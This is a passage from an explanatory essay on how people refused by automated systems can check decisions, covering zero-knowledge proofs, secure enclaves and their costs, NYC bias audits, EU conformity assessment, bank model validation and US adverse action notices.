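1. Before it knows whom it will be deciding about, the organisation commits to the program that contains its rule. It publishes the commitment somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper or the Federal Register, the official journal of the US government.
2. It runs the program on a case, then commits to the input and the outcome.
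3. It makes a zero-knowledge proof that the three commitments fit together, and either publishes the proof or sends it to the person with the decision.
4. If somebody challenges the decision, a court or other overseer can order the organisation to open the commitments, in confidence if necessary, and check the contents against what it published.

The date in the first stage matters because a corrupt tax authority could pick the people it wanted to investigate, guess what was in their tax returns, and write a rule that would select them. It cannot do this if it has to commit to the rule before the returns arrive. An early commitment also lets a regulator approve a rule in advance and lets everyone else confirm that the approved version was used. Kroll and colleagues mention that this has been a problem in American elections, where officials have sometimes run updated voting software that nobody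 had certified.

If every applicant's proof refers to the same published commitment, the lender must have used the same rule for all of them. Applicants need a public list of the lender's commitments, because otherwise the lender could send each person a different one and apply a different rule to each. A lender that retrains its model every quarter needs a new commitment each time, so its proofs show consistency only within a quarter. Some models adjust themselves after every decision. The lender could commit to the method of adjustment, but two identical applicants might still get different results a day apart.

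Kroll and colleagues apply their scheme to the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department awards 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year. Some entrants suspected that the department favoured particular people, and programming errors led it to announce incorrect results at first for the 2012 lottery. Nobody could check a draw by repeating it, because the software took fresh random numbers from the computer each time. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random choices from a single starting value, which the department and outsiders would choose together, perhaps by adding numbers from a public ceremony to one the department had committed to beforehand. The department could then prove that the committed program, run on the committed list of entrants, produced the announced winners.

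An official could still add invented entrants to the list and give any visa they won to a friend. The program would treat the invented names like the real ones, and the proof would verify. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that proving nobody has padded the list is technically difficult. They also want an overseer to read the program and confirm that it implements the statute, because a proof that a program ran does not establish that it was the program Congress intended.

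### The proof in the refused loan

The loan applicant's case has the same weakness. Let A be the lender's commitment to its model p̂ and threshold τ, let B be its commitment to the file x̃, and let C be its commitment to the decision d. The lender then proves this statement:

> A contains a model p̂ and a threshold τ, B contains a file x̃, and C contains a decision d, where d is "refuse" if p̂(x̃) ≤ τ and "approve" otherwise.

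A zero-knowledge proof of this kind shows that this output is the committed model's result on this input. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical claim in almost the same words.

In this case p̂(x̃) is 0.58, τ is 0.60 and d is "refuse", so the statement is true and the proof verifies, even though the missed payments in the file are the namesake's. The applicant's true data, x, do not appear in the statement, so no error in the file can make it false. Better cryptography would not help, because soundness guarantees only that the statement the lender proves is true.

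The proof also does not establish that 0.58 was a sensible estimate, since a model that scored people by the length of their surnames would pass the same check.

Much of the research on verifiable machine learning concerns cases where false inputs are less of a problem. Peng and colleagues describe a customer who sends her own data to a cloud service and wants to be sure it ran the model she paid for. She knows what the inputs were because she sent them. A loan applicant knows what she wrote on the form, but the lender gets much of its other data about her from a credit bureau.

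The lender could put her in the customer's position by giving her the file and the key to B while keeping A closed. She would then see the false entries and know that the model had used these data, not a version the lender had tidied up after she complained. This would reveal what kinds of information the model uses, but not how it weighs them. The protocol permits this disclosure but does not require it.

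### Choosing what else to prove

A lender could add conditions to the statement. For example, if the credit bureau digitally signed each report, the lender could prove that the file in B contains a report with a valid signature. This would show that the lender had not invented or altered the missed payments. If the bureau had confused the two women, the record would be false but its signature would still be valid. The applicant would at least know from the proof to complain to the bureau.

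To catch the mistake, a condition would have to test identity. For example, the lender might have to prove that every account in the file matches the applicant's date of birth as well as her name. The namesake's account would probably fail that test, so the lender could not produce the proof. But somebody has to think of this condition beforehand, and it would not protect an applicant if an identity thief had opened an account in her name, because the thief would have given the right date of birth.

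Kroll and colleagues suggest proving that an applicant's score would have been the same if her gender were reversed. The lender's program calculates the score twice, changing only the gender, and the proof covers both calculations. Any model that does not take gender as an input will pass. Such a model may still disadvantage women through something correlated with gender, such as part-time work, so this proof would be little evidence of the effect on women as a group.

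Proofs can also address effects on groups. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) discusses a system by Toreini and colleagues for verifying two common measures of fairness without revealing the model or the data. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants from each group. Equalised odds requires approval rates to be the same across groups among good borrowers, and also among bad borrowers.

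A lender can pass one of these measures and fail another. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 700 of the men and 500 of the women would repay. The lender approves 80 per cent of those who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, whatever their sex. This satisfies equalised odds, but the lender approves 620 men (560 + 60) and only 500 women (400 + 100), so it fails demographic parity by 12 percentage points. It could publish a valid proof of the measure it passes and not mention the other. In practice, the lender also does not know which of the people it refused would have repaid, so someone has to decide how to estimate that before anyone can prove equalised odds.

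Kroll and colleagues say that technical tools for fairness generally need a precise definition of what to enforce, but that people disagree about what counts as unacceptable discrimination. The framework that Scaramuzza and colleagues propose for auditing financial-risk models produces proofs of well-defined computational statements, and an auditor then judges what they mean for compliance with the law. A lender can prove that approval rates in a given set of applications differed by less than five percentage points, but it can't prove that it treats people fairly until someone has defined fairness as a calculation. Proving that an explanation is genuine also requires such a definition.

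### Running the model in a secure enclave

A secure enclave avoids most of the mathematics. It is a protected area of a processor whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or alter. When a program starts inside it, the hardware computes a hash of the program's code and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can confirm from this signature which program is running.

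*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a secret model on secret questions, so the two sides don't have to trust each other with them. Because many enclaves have too little memory for a large model at full size, an enclave can first compress the provider's model and record that the compressed version came from the original.

For the audit, the provider loads the encrypted model into a fresh enclave, and the auditor loads the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that ties the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. The record then goes into a public log.

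The last step is ordinary use, in which a customer sends a request to the model in an enclave and receives an answer and a signed record. The record links the request and the answer to the model and its audit result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident to prove that the car was running the model that had passed its audit.

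A lender could run its scoring model the same way. The applicant would get a signed record that the audited model received her file and returned a score of 0.58, but the false entries in the file would go undetected, as they do with a cryptographic proof.

The main difference is whom everyone has to trust. The test used enclaves from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, so AWS vouched for the whole arrangement. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves, for example by observing side effects of the computation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the procedure on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But this makes the model easier to leak, because breaking any one enclave is enough.

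They tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They used 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic language.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| In an enclave, on 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Without an enclave, on 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
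| Without an enclave, on 8 cores, at the same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 |
| On a graphics processor, without an enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the graphics processor, which cost $0.12. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that figure compares the graphics processor with ordinary processor cores, which cost $2.61 and have no enclave.

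Most of the 48-fold difference comes from using an ordinary processor, which is poorly suited to running language models. The enclave itself accounts for a factor of only 2.2. Some graphics processors now support enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that a finished system using them could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. The difference hardly matters for a conventional credit model, which is small enough to run quickly on any processor.

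Compression also reduced accuracy. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider audit the compressed model and deploy the original, because the compressed model approximates it. The enclave's record proves that the compressed model was made from the original, but not that the two behave alike, and the 7.5-point gap suggests some caution.

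### What does a proof cost?

A zero-knowledge proof does not depend on any manufacturer, but making one takes far more computing than the decision itself. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) give two reasons for this in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. AI chips are fast because they handle 8- or 16-bit numbers, whereas proofs use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. Proving one step of additional training for a 7-billion-parameter model involves about 2.9 terabytes of these values. Checking a proof is much easier and usually takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

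The computation these proofs require is already manageable for credit scoring. A traditional credit scorecard has only a few dozen parameters, and Scaramuzza and colleagues list existing proof systems for logistic regression and decision trees, which lenders commonly use. *Jolt Atlas* (2026), which describes a system for proving larger models, gives an idea of the upper end. It reports proving one run of a small language model with about 250,000 parameters in 14 seconds on a laptop, against 237 seconds for an older toolkit. At 14 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 loan decisions would take one laptop about 39 hours.

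Until recently, cryptographic proofs were impractical for large language models. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports a proving time of 599 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters, six times faster than an earlier system on the same hardware. For a model with 13 billion parameters, *DiFR* (2025) cites a proving time of 803 seconds per pass and an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

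That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove a whole sequence at once. Longer sequences also take less time per token, because some of the work in a proof is fixed. In tests on two versions of GPT-2, *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) found that going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied proving time by only about 1.8. Per-token figures can therefore be much higher for short inputs than for long ones, so comparisons between systems are rough at best.

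In May 2026, *Toward Web 4.0* described the most capable system as needing about 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, and concluded that other kinds of verification would be needed for now. Proofs have since become much faster. In Solberg's tests, *Sable* proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable reported proving a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second.

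*Sable* is not suitable for a lender with a secret model, however, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. It is meant for models that anybody can download, and for verifiers, such as auditors, who can handle a 135-megabyte proof.

A provider can also keep a model's weights secret at this scale. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Solberg describes its test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only about 16 billion for each token. With the weights hidden, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor when it processes 24 inputs together. *Anthropic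 open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times compared with running the model alone.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token of the answer, on a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That might be enough for a lender whose model reads a short summary of an application and answers "approve" or "refuse", but several months of bank statements would not fit. An optional setting checks every token of the answer, but by a looser standard.

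Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. *Sable*'s version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version disagreed with its original at 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions in two sets of text. If a lender made decisions with the original model but proved the output of the whole-number version, some borderline applicants would receive proofs that did not match their decisions. The lender would therefore have to make its decisions with the whole-number version and test that version for accuracy.

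Organisations that can accept a weaker guarantee can use faster checks. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a full proof, which took 388 seconds, with a method that commits to the whole computation in under 6 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network.

Making full proofs only on request would also save money, and Scaramuzza and colleagues think zero-knowledge audits are most worthwhile in this setting. A lender that had committed to its model, the file and the decision at the time could produce the proof months later, because it could no longer change any of them. But most applicants would receive no proof, and only those who already suspected something would be likely to request one.

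### Will a certified model behave the same way later?

Lenders may also want to certify a property of the model as a whole, such as its accuracy. A commitment ensures that the model in use is the one that passed the test. Scaramuzza and colleagues illustrate the need for this with the Volkswagen scandal that broke in 2015, in which the company's software had made its cars behave differently during emissions tests than on the road.

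But even if a model stays the same, its certificate may not hold on new data. Luck and colleagues show that this can happen when the provider already knows the test set, even if the cryptography is sound and the new data come from the same population as the test data.

Their remedy is to use test data that are independent of both the model and its training data. The provider has to commit to the finished model before it learns anything about the test. The auditor then draws new cases from the relevant population, and the provider proves how the committed model performs on them. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes this test will also have the certified property when it is used on the same kind of cases, up to a small error that the auditor can calculate.

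If an auditor tests a model on n cases that had no influence on it, a standard result in statistics shows that the chance of its measured accuracy exceeding its true accuracy by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 cases, the chance of overstating accuracy by two percentage points or more is at most exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. If the provider could take the test cases into account when it built the model, the formula does not apply, however many cases there are.

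The need for independent test data makes certification more laborious. Once the provider has seen a set of test cases, the auditor can't safely use them to test the provider's next model, and public benchmarks are unsuitable from the start. Luck and colleagues conclude that a secure system of audits needs a continuing supply of fresh data. Collecting that data could be slow for loans, because nobody knows whether a new borrower will repay until much of the loan term has passed. An auditor could use older loans that the lender has never seen, perhaps from another bank, but those borrowers may differ from the people who apply to this one. The guarantee also covers only the population the auditor sampled, so it weakens if a recession changes who applies for loans and who can repay them.

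## What does an auditor's certificate tell the person affected?

An auditor has to supply the fresh test data that Luck and colleagues call for, and must also decide what to test. Most assurances that organisations now give about their models rest on this kind of human judgement and involve no cryptography. A lender might tell the refused applicant that an independent firm had audited its model. To judge how useful that audit was to her, she would need to know what the firm examined, what standard and evidence it used, how confident it was and who hired it.

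### What does an audit opinion assert?

The scope of an audit is the system, period and property that the auditor examined. An audit of last year's model for racial bias does not cover this year's model, or mistakes in credit files. The criteria are the standard against which the auditor judges the system. Somebody has to choose a measure of fairness before an auditor can assess it, just as they would before a proof, and must also set a pass mark before the auditor can give an opinion.

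Auditors often check only a sample of decisions. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of a lender's 100,000 decisions, picked at random, and finds no mistakes. If 1 per cent of the decisions were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but almost 1,000 decisions could still be wrong.

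Accountants distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state a positive conclusion, for example that a lender's report on its model is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that nothing has come to light to suggest the report is wrong. An auditor can also run tests agreed with the client and report the results without an overall conclusion. Even a positive conclusion covers only material errors, which are those large enough to affect the people who rely on the report. One wrong refusal in 100,000 matters to the person refused but is not material to an investor.

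The organisation under audit usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point to evidence from environmental regulation that outside auditors sometimes report false data. They cite, for example, an experiment in India in which Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than those the factories hired in the usual way.

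Audits of hiring software in New York, conformity assessments under the EU's AI Act and the validation of models at American banks differ in most of these respects:

| | Who does the work | Criteria | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York bias audit | An independent auditor hired by the employer | Prescribed statistics by sex and race, with no pass mark | A summary on the employer's website |
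| EU conformity assessment of a hiring or credit model | The company that supplies the model | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems | The supplier's declaration that it complies |
| US bank model validation | The bank's staff or outside experts | The model's purpose and the bank's own performance limits | Usually nothing, though supervisors can examine the work |

### New York's bias audits

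New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test of mandatory audits so far. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to get an independent bias audit every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each sex and racial group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who advance. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men apply and 100 advance, a rate of 0.50, while 150 women apply and 66 advance, a rate of 0.44. The impact ratio for women is 0.44/0.50, or 0.88.

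Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 does not require any particular ratio, but many people would call 0.88 a pass.

Suppose the software misread one woman's CV, recorded two years of experience instead of twelve, and rejected her. With the correct figure, she would have taken the place of the lowest-ranked woman who advanced. Sixty-six women would still have advanced, so the ratio would still be 0.88. The ratio depends on four totals, so a tool that chose the 66 women by lot would get the same ratio.

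The ratio can also miss unequal treatment of groups. For tools that score candidates, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men and 5 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. This is a practical problem because employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) observes.

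The city's rules prescribe these statistics but leave much else to the auditor. According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the matters left open include how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In accounting terms, the audit is closest to an agreed set of tests without an overall conclusion.

### How many employers posted an audit?

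Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the documents as a job seeker might. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list mainly of firms that had hired the university's recent graduates. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers for corrections.

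The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both. Restricting the sample to the 267 employers with openings in New York made little difference, since 14 of them had posted audit reports and 12 had posted notices. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking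 the law, uses no such tool or considers its tool exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

The audits that employers did post may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in this sample were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and people in the industry thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Employers have a reason to hold back bad results, because plaintiffs could use a low ratio in a discrimination suit, which may cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

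### What did the posted audits contain?

Gerchick and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier figure of nine low ratios in 386, because one audit contains many ratios and the later collection was much larger. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

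Some of the audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an audit may include few or none of the posting employer's candidates. Auditors may also use artificial test data when there is too little real data, as they did in 16 per cent of the reports. In at least one case, the auditor generated candidates' scores with a random-number function. Random scores might well show equal treatment, but they provide no evidence about the tool.

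Missing information was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some candidates was unknown, and in several it was unknown for far more candidates than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these gaps could affect a group's selection rate. If *a* applicants are known to belong to a group, *s* of them were selected, and the sex or race of *x* further applicants is unknown, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

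In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 66/200, or 0.33, if none of them advanced, and 116/200, or 0.58, if all of them did. With the men's rate still at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.66 to 1.16, but the audit would report 0.88.

On this calculation, 70 per cent of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share fell to 28 per cent. The lower figure is more realistic, but even on that figure many of the apparent passes are still uncertain.

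Readers of an audit report may not notice any of this. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of candidates, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the auditor had failed a tool.

### Who checks the audits?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement system ineffective.

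The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. They also re-examined the published audits of 32 companies that the department had already checked, and found at least 17 potential instances of non-compliance where the department had found one. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints.

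Relying on complaints was a doubtful plan even if every call had reached the right office, because a rejected candidate usually cannot tell whether the law covers the software, and an impact ratio would not alert her to a mistake in her own case. The contrast between 1 and 17 also makes it less reassuring to hear that the regulator has checked a company's audit.

### When the supplier assesses itself

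Under the EU's AI Act, a conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The assessment covers the product and how its supplier manages it, so it is much broader than a New York bias audit, but it does not examine what the system decided about any particular person.

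The Act calls the supplier the provider. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, an outside certifier called a notified body may have to do the assessment. The provider can generally choose the notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, but a public authority takes this role when the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities. For the other listed uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body.

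A law firm's copy of the Act, Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then uses its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies. It also verifies that its design and development process matches the documentation.

A provider that assesses itself has full access to its model and training data, which Wright and colleagues say New York's auditors typically lack because employers lease their tools from other companies. But the provider also has the most to lose from reporting a bad result. Authorities can demand the documentation later, so a false declaration carries some risk, but the refused applicant would be relying on the provider's word.

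She cannot yet count on even that, because the EU has postponed the obligations for these systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). A conformity assessment also does not satisfy the Act's separate right to an explanation.

### How banks validate their models

American banks have examined their own models for much longer. The three federal banking agencies adopted the current guidance in April 2026, replacing a version first issued in 2011. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026).

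Under the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, reviewers validate a model by assessing whether its design, assumptions and data are sound, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A bank that followed this demanding guidance would probably learn more about its model than a New York employer learns from an impact ratio.

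But the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples are losses, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions. Under this definition, a wrongful refusal matters to the extent that it costs the bank money. The guidance mentions that people affected by a model's results may raise useful questions about its methods, but this refers to business managers. Fair-lending law protects applicants separately.

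Comparing outputs with later events also cannot reveal wrongful refusals, because the bank never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. Checking the quality of the input data might reveal them, because a bank that often confused people with similar names could find this in its files.

Banks do not have to follow the guidance. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management is unsafe or leads to a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. The OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for those systems to its examiners in November, and it covers credit decisions among other uses. The refused applicant's lender, with a conventional scoring model, would come under the April guidance. If it switched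 to a language model that read applications, it would come under the November framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that framework likewise sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

### How good is the case for audits?

Defenders of audits can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that an audit is meant to justify the system as a whole, so it is unfair to fault it for missing one misread CV. An audit can also find patterns that no applicant could see, and it leaves the work to experts, an arrangement that Huang and Grote compare with public trust in science.

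The New York evidence supports the point about patterns, which Kroll and colleagues also make. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a disparity large enough to break the four-fifths rule, and candidates would have been unlikely to discover these disparities through individual appeals.

In practice, audits do not always examine whole populations. Besides the missing data, New York's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the sample, which often removed Native American and Pacific Islander candidates from the results. The exclusion has a statistical justification, since a ratio calculated from a handful of people is unreliable, but the audit then offers no assurance to the people in those groups.

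The Comptroller's staff found problems that the city's department had missed in the same documents, so the checker's expertise matters. But New York did not reliably assure the public that the experts had done their work properly, and the EU procedure for credit and hiring models does not require an outside expert. The need for expertise is a good reason to have audits, but people also need some evidence about the auditor before they can trust a particular certificate.

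Several of the defects look fixable. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would publish them in one place, and that old audits stay available when new ones appear. Wright and colleagues suggest defining the law's scope by what a tool does, so that employers could not exempt themselves by describing their hiring process differently. They also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio.

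### Which of the six goals can a certificate serve?

A certificate is most useful for finding system-wide faults. With good enough data, an auditor can compare groups, measure error rates and look for common causes. But addressing these faults also means correcting the cases of people who never complained, and Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a disparity after publishing it.

An audit can support consistent rules if the auditor confirms that every case went through the version tested. Many of the New York reports could not show this because they did not identify the tool's version. A commitment or an enclave's signed record could provide that evidence.

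On legality, an audit can give a regulator or a court evidence of discrimination, and the documents behind a conformity assessment can help an authority check compliance. Neither gives a person who was refused the grounds for the decision, so she cannot use either to argue that those grounds were unlawful. An audit report also does little to help her plan, since an impact ratio does not show which qualifications count. The separate notice that New York employers owe candidates is more useful for planning, because it must identify the characteristics the tool assesses. And an audit does not give her a hearing, because the auditor has no duty to listen to her and no power to change the decision.

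Audits only partly help to make outcomes correct. An audit that leads a lender to improve its model will prevent some mistakes, but it will not normally find the ones in individual files. Auditors could do better if they contacted some of the people refused. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 200 of them because of false entries. An auditor who picked 500 refusals at random and asked those people to check their files could expect to find about 10 of the mistakes. If most of the 10 came from matching records by name without a date of birth, the lender could search all 10,000 files for the same fault and reconsider the refusals it had caused.

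## What must a lender tell someone it refuses?

An auditor who contacted a sample of refused applicants could find some of the false entries in their files, but most of the people affected would not be in the sample. American lenders already have to contact every refused applicant, and since 1976 federal law has entitled those applicants to the lender's main reasons. Someone who gets a reason that makes no sense to her may look at her file. European law also gives people a right to an explanation, but in a recent Austrian case there were strong signs that the explanation was false.

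### Reasons, scores and credit files

Two American statutes determine what a refused applicant learns. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending and requires a lender to give a refused applicant its reasons in an adverse action notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates credit bureaus and lets people correct the information the bureaus hold about them.

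Under ECOA, a lender can either give its reasons without being asked or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, contains the detailed rules. A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. If it makes her ask for the reasons, she has 60 days to do so and the lender has another 30 to reply. A lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous year can do all this orally.

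The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, it is not enough for the lender to say that it followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. These statements are true of almost anyone a scoring model turns down and wouldn't help the applicant find a mistake.

The official commentary on the rule, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal factor, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the age of her car counted heavily against her, the lender has to tell her so. The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons, but suggests that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

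It also lets American lenders give little more than a list of factors as their statement of reasons. They don't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice can cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

If the lender used a credit bureau's report, the FCRA also requires it to name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about her credit. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample notices that combine these disclosures with the reasons required under ECOA.

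A lender cannot give the key factors in place of its own reasons. The key factors explain the credit bureau's score, but the lender may have refused the applicant over something the bureau never considered, such as her income. It is also not enough for the lender to say that it consulted a credit report. According to the commentary, if the lender refused her because the report shows delinquent debts, the notice must give those debts as the reason.

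### The refused applicant's notice

Suppose the lender in the loan example uses a scorecard that converts its estimates into points. The threshold of 0.60 becomes 100 points and the applicant's 0.58 becomes 92. The lender bases its points for payment history on the credit bureau's report and credit score.

The lender must then decide which factors were the principal reasons for the refusal. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results.

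| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 8 | 32 | 38 |
| Card balances | 20 | 22 | 34 |
| Length of employment | 14 | 20 | 22 |
| Income relative to debts | 50 | 27 | 30 |

Payment history comes first under either method, with a shortfall of 24 or 30 points. Next comes length of employment under the first method (6 points) but card balances under the second (14 points), so two honest lenders with the same scorecard could send her different lists. Using the first method, a shortened version of her notice might read:

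> We have refused your application for a personal loan. Our principal reasons were:
>
> 1. Delinquent credit obligations with others
> 2. Length of employment
>
> We relied partly on a report from Example Credit Bureau (address and free telephone number). The bureau did not take part in our decision and cannot give you our reasons. If you ask within 60 days, it must send you a free copy of your report. You can dispute anything there that you think is wrong or incomplete.
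>
> We also used a credit score from the same bureau. On 3 September your score was 640, on a scale from 300 to 850. The factors that lowered it most were recent missed payments and high card balances.
>
> Federal law prohibits us from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age. (Name and address of the agency responsible.)

The applicant has always paid on time, so the first reason should surprise her. When she gets the report, she will find two missed payments on an account she never opened. She can dispute them with the credit bureau. Under the FCRA, the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it cannot verify. Without the false entries, she would have 46 points for payment history and 130 in total, well above the threshold.

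A proof that the lender's model returned 0.58 for her file would have shown her only that she scored below the threshold. The notice is much weaker evidence, because she has to take the lender's word for it, but it contains the one fact she needs.

It also doesn't give her the estimate or the threshold, so she can't tell whether correcting the file would change the result. Both methods select the factors on which she fell furthest below average, so they could omit a false entry that lowered her score by only a few points, even if those points caused the refusal. If the lender had offered the reasons only on request, she might never have asked for them.

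Regulation B also gives her no right to appeal. The lender doesn't have to hear her objection or reconsider the application after the credit bureau corrects its file. Her right to dispute an error is against the credit bureau, so she may have to apply again.

### Can a model be too complex for reasons?

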